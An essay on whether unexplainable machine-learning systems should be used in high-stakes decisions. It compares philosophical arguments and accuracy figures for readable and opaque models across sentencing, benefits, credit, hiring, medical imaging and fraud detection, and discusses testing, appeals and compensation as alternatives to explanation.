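### The case for keeping opaque systems out

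A House of Lords committee proposed a much stricter rule in *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* (2018). It concluded that nobody should deploy a system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of deep neural networks. The rule would apply equally to cancer scans and loans, and it doesn't specify who must find the explanation satisfactory.

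Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, proposed a narrower rule in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). For some high-stakes decisions, she would forbid a black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. She argues that if a post-hoc explanation matched a model perfectly, we could use the explanation as the model and discard the original. If explanations are wrong for one applicant in ten, we can't tell which ones to trust. A weaker version of the rule would make companies that introduce a black box report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

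Rudin also argues that such an alternative often exists, because the more models predict equally well from the same data, the more likely it is that at least one of them is simple. Her rule doesn't specify how much accuracy to give up for an explanation, so it's hard to apply when the black box is slightly more accurate.

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations for "informed self-advocacy", the ability to pursue and defend their own interests within institutions that have power over them. They need to know the rules so they can plan ahead, and how the institution applied them so they can hold it to account. Her argument doesn't rely on models making mistakes. For example, a warehouse worker whose shifts depended on a secret score couldn't tell whether to work faster, swap tasks or complain, even if the score were perfectly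 accurate.

This seems to be the best argument for restriction, because it would still hold if the systems were better tested. It is strongest where people deal with an institution repeatedly and can change what they do. On this argument, a patient having a single scan has much less reason to care how the software read the image, as long as the doctor explains the diagnosis and the choices.

### The case for judging systems by their results

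Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has never required the kind of explanation people now demand from AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain. Plausible theories about how treatments work have also misled doctors. London would rather have good evidence that a system is accurate and reliable for a particular use.

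In *Transparent AI*, Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) imagine a diagnostic tool that is wrong 2% of the time and can't explain its diagnoses, and a doctor who is wrong 15% of the time and can explain them. They expect most people to hesitate before trusting the tool. But among 1,000 patients, the tool would make 20 mistakes and the doctor 150. A hospital that insisted on explanations would accept 130 more mistakes and should have a good reason to give those patients.

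A case from the 1990s shows how figures like these can mislead. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana, Yin Lou and colleagues, describes how researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A neural network did better than logistic regression, but a more readable model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthma patients in the records died less often because hospitals gave them intensive care, so a hospital that used the rule to send them home could have killed them.

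The researchers decided not to use the neural network, because it might have learned the same pattern or another one they couldn't see. More testing on the old records would not have helped, since the pattern was true of those records. London could reply that the hospital needed to test the system in its intended use. That is right in principle, but someone has to suspect a danger before they can design a safe trial, and here the readable model revealed the danger.

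*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument for testing to fields other than medicine. They share Rudin's view that a post-hoc explanation is either unfaithful or makes the black box unnecessary. They mainly propose that qualified experts check a system's predictions against real outcomes and certify its performance. They distinguish trust, a feeling of confidence, from reliance, which can be based on a good record without any understanding of the system. However, neither trust nor reliance is much use to an applicant who wants to contest one refusal.

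Scott Robbins makes a different objection in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019). He thinks the decision needs explaining, rather than the person or system that made it. A surgeon can cite a biopsy result to justify removing a tumour, whatever software prompted the biopsy. If a decision does need an explanation, someone must be able to check that the considerations behind it were acceptable. The catch is that if we already know which considerations are acceptable, we could write them down as rules and wouldn't need machine learning.

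The first half of this argument is convincing and fits the laws on health insurance, but the catch is weaker. A bank may know that late payments and existing debts are acceptable considerations without knowing how much each should count. It can restrict a model to those features and use past data to set the points, which is roughly how a scorecard works. Robbins also supports opaque systems less than he first appears to, because he would keep them away from any decision that itself needs explaining.

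### Whether AI has to meet a higher standard than people

John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan ask in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) whether critics hold AI to a standard that humans don't meet. We accept reasons such as "the evidence was weak" from a judge or a manager. We don't ask how their neurons produced the decision, and they couldn't tell us. Zerilli and colleagues think we should ask AI only for the same kind of reasons.

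Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making: For a Double Standard of Transparency* (2022) that some situations, such as automated transport, justify requiring more transparency from algorithms than from people. If a human driver misses a stop sign, they were probably tired or distracted, and we can ask them. Researchers have made image classifiers misread a stop sign by putting a few stickers on it, which wouldn't confuse a person. To understand that mistake, we have to look at how the system works.

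The number of people affected also matters, because a faulty model affects everyone the bank scores, while a biased loan officer affects only the applicants that officer handles.

Many opaque systems would struggle to meet even the standards already applied to human decisions. A public official who cuts someone's benefit already has to give reasons, and courts in Idaho and The Hague ruled against governments whose systems were too secret to examine. The objection that AI is unfairly held to a higher standard is more persuasive where people decide without explaining themselves. If a company replaces an unexplainable ranking of CVs with a manager's gut feeling, the rejected candidate is no better informed.

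### How much accuracy an explainable model costs

The case against restricting unexplainable systems is much weaker if an explainable model would do just as well. For data in tables, such as income and payment history, it often does. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Sven Kruschel, Nico Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. An additive model adds up the amounts that each feature contributes, and anyone can read those amounts off a graph.

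Other comparisons gave similar results for tabular data, but not for images and text. The decimals in the table below are AUC values. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case, such as a patient who died, above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Data | Prediction | More readable model | More opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | New offence within two years | 66.8% correct | 65.2% correct |
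| Table | Death from pneumonia | 0.858 | 0.846 |
| Table | Income above $50,000 | 0.928 | 0.927 |
| Mammograms | Breast cancer within one year | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Photographs | Species of bird | 76–80% correct | 82.5% correct |
| Text | Whether a film review is positive | 91% correct | 97% correct |

The first row comes from Julia Dressel and Hany Farid's *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018). Their readable model used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. COMPAS, the commercial tool in the Loomis case, was 65.4% accurate on the same people. The pneumonia figures are from Caruana and colleagues, who built an additive model on the old data. They could see the misleading effect of asthma in the model, so a doctor could correct it. The income figures come from *InterpretML* (2019), by Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, who developed the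 additive model they were testing.

For mammograms, the accuracy gap between explainable and opaque models is large enough to matter. In *AsymMirai* (2024), Jon Donnelly and colleagues simplified an opaque model called Mirai so that it bases its prediction on differences between the left and right breast. Given 100 random pairs of one woman who develops cancer within a year and one who doesn't, the simpler model would rate the wrong woman as higher risk in about five more pairs than Mirai would. It still uses part of Mirai's neural network to process the images, so people can only partly follow how it reaches a prediction.

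The result for images depends on whether experts can name the features that matter. The bird figures come from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), by Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, who trained a network to identify concepts such as wing colour and then predict the species from them. This reduced accuracy somewhat for birds, but not for knee X-rays, where the concepts were signs doctors already look for, such as bone spurs.

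A linear model that works directly from pixels, without any neural network, gets about 40% of pictures right in a standard ten-category test, while the best networks get more than 99%. The film-review figures compare a 2012 model that adds up weights for words and word pairs with a 2019 neural network. Today's language models would widen the gap in accuracy, and for a task such as summarising a medical file there is no readable model to compare them with.

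Even a small average difference in accuracy between opaque and explainable models can matter. If a lender has 10,000 applicants, one percentage point is 100 decisions. Opaque models may also become more accurate than explainable ones on tabular data. Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025) that a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables beat earlier methods on small datasets. And some models that count as explainable are hard for anyone to follow, such as an additive model with 300 curves. A fair test would compare the opaque model with one that the organisation could explain to the people it refuses.

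### Six kinds of decision

Whether an opaque system is acceptable depends on more than its accuracy. Five questions separate the main cases:

| | Does the person have a claim to reasons? | Can anyone check the outcome? | Can errors be reversed? | Is there an adequate simpler model? | Would explaining invite gaming? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Criminal sentencing** | Very strong | Poorly | No | Yes | Little |
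| **Welfare benefits** | Very strong | Yes, against the law and documents | Money yes, hardship no | Yes, often the legal rules | Little |
| **Credit** | Strong | Only for people who got loans | Partly | Yes | Some |
| **Hiring** | Moderate, weaker in US law | Poorly | Rarely | For basic requirements, yes; for whole CVs, unclear | A lot |
| **Medical imaging** | Strong for the diagnosis, weaker for how software read the scan | Usually, by biopsy or follow-up | A false alarm usually, a missed cancer often not | Often not | Hardly at all |
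| **Fraud detection** | Weak for a check, strong for a sanction | Partly | A blocked payment yes, an accusation less so | Often | A lot |

The case for excluding unexplainable systems is strongest in criminal sentencing. A court can't properly verify a high-risk score, because nobody can see what a prisoner would have done if the judge had released them. The prisoner can't get back the time spent in prison. The state also gains nothing measurable by using the secret model behind the score, because a model with two features is as accurate.

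For welfare benefits, the law usually defines who is eligible, and officials can check claims against that definition, so there is no need to predict eligibility with an opaque model. But simple systems can also be flawed. Australia's Robodebt scheme spread people's annual income evenly across the year to work out whether they had been overpaid. The calculation was easy to explain, but it was unlawful and gave wrong results for people with irregular work.

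Credit is a closer call, because lenders can check millions of past loans. But they don't learn whether the people they refused would have repaid, and additive models are accurate enough that lenders have little reason to use an opaque one. Some applicants will respond to an explanation by changing only how their finances look, for example by moving a debt for a month. Most of what lenders call gaming is harmless, though, since paying down a credit card lowers the borrower's risk.

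Employers have worse evidence because they never find out how rejected candidates would have performed, and managers' ratings of the people they hired may share the software's biases. An explanation such as "you didn't mention project management" encourages candidates to add the phrase. That is a reason to judge skills with a work test, which candidates can't pass by adding words, but not a good reason to reject people without telling them why.

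Medical imaging is the best case for using an opaque system. Doctors can usually find out later whether the scan showed cancer, patients can't game the system, and systems that people can understand often perform worse. A hospital can use the software to point out suspicious areas, and the doctor can justify treatment with a biopsy. Mistakes are harder to find among the patients the software cleared, so a hospital should follow up with some of them too.

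Fraud detection needs different rules for checks and for the decisions that follow them. A bank that tells customers exactly what triggers a check also tells criminals what to avoid, and a check that takes an honest customer two minutes needs little explanation. But once the bank closes the account, or an agency stops someone's benefit, the person needs to know what they are accused of. The organisation can give them the evidence from the investigation and keep the detection model secret.

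The writers above would not all accept these conclusions. None of them discusses all six cases, and London writes only about medicine, so most entries in this table extend their arguments:

| | Lords committee | Rudin | Vredenburgh | London | Robbins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Criminal sentencing** | Keep out | Use the simple model, if any | Keep out | Keep out until someone can test it properly | Keep out |
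| **Welfare benefits** | Keep out | Use readable rules | Keep out | Little to gain from it | Keep out of refusals |
| **Credit** | Keep out | Use an additive model | Allow only if applicants can learn the rules | Allow if tests include people the lender would refuse | Keep out of refusals |
| **Hiring** | Keep out | Use a simple model if it does as well | Keep out of rejections | Keep out until better tests exist | Keep out of rejections |
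| **Medical imaging** | Delay | Allow if it is clearly better | Allow if the doctor explains the diagnosis | Allow after trials | Allow as a prompt for further tests |
| **Fraud detection** | Keep out of sanctions | Use a simple model if it does as well | Allow checks, explain sanctions | Allow if tested | Allow checks, explain sanctions |

Zerilli and colleagues would hold a system to the same standard of explanation as a person in the same job. This would require a lot from a system doing a judge's work but very little from one that rejects job applicants for an American employer. Günther and Kasirzadeh would sometimes require more than we ask of a person, most plausibly where a system can fail in ways no person would.

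There is more agreement about particular uses than the general arguments suggest. Everyone except the Lords committee has some reason to allow an opaque system for reading scans, and nobody has a good argument for using one in sentencing. The UK citizens' juries made a similar distinction between medicine and criminal justice. The remaining disputes are about credit and hiring, and in credit the accuracy figures support Rudin's position.

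### What can replace an explanation

If an opaque system stays in use, the organisation can offer other protections, such as testing, which shows how often the system is right and which regulators can repeat. Under Maryland's HB 1563, health insurers report their refusals every quarter and the state can investigate a significant rise, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws*. These reports could expose a new model that suddenly refuses too many people, but would be less likely to expose one that had wrongly refused the same number of people for years.

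Good test results are also no help to someone refused because of a missing credit limit, who still needs to see the data.

An appeal to a person with the power to decide can correct such a mistake. It works best if the reviewer examines the case before seeing the system's recommendation and then gives their own reasons. Mondaq describes a Louisiana proposal that would stop insurers from using AI again when a patient challenges its use in a refusal. This makes sense because a second run of the same system would probably repeat the mistake.

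But the power to overrule a system doesn't give a reviewer grounds for doing so. The EDPS (2026), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, warns that how well human oversight works depends heavily on how organisations design it and carry it out. Most people don't appeal even when given reasons, so an organisation that relies on appeals should also review a random sample of unchallenged refusals.

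Compensation gives organisations a financial reason to avoid mistakes they can't explain. A lender could owe a fixed sum to anyone it wrongly refused, without the applicant having to show how the model failed. Bank supervisors similarly limit how much a bank can save by using a complex model, which controls the damage from the model's errors even if supervisors don't understand what caused them.

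Australia repaid the money it had wrongly collected under Robodebt, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Compensation can cover a debt or a lost wage, but it can't give someone back a year in prison or treat a cancer that has spread. Vredenburgh thinks people need to know how to avoid being refused again, and they can't learn that from a payment. And people can claim compensation only if they find out that the decision was wrong.
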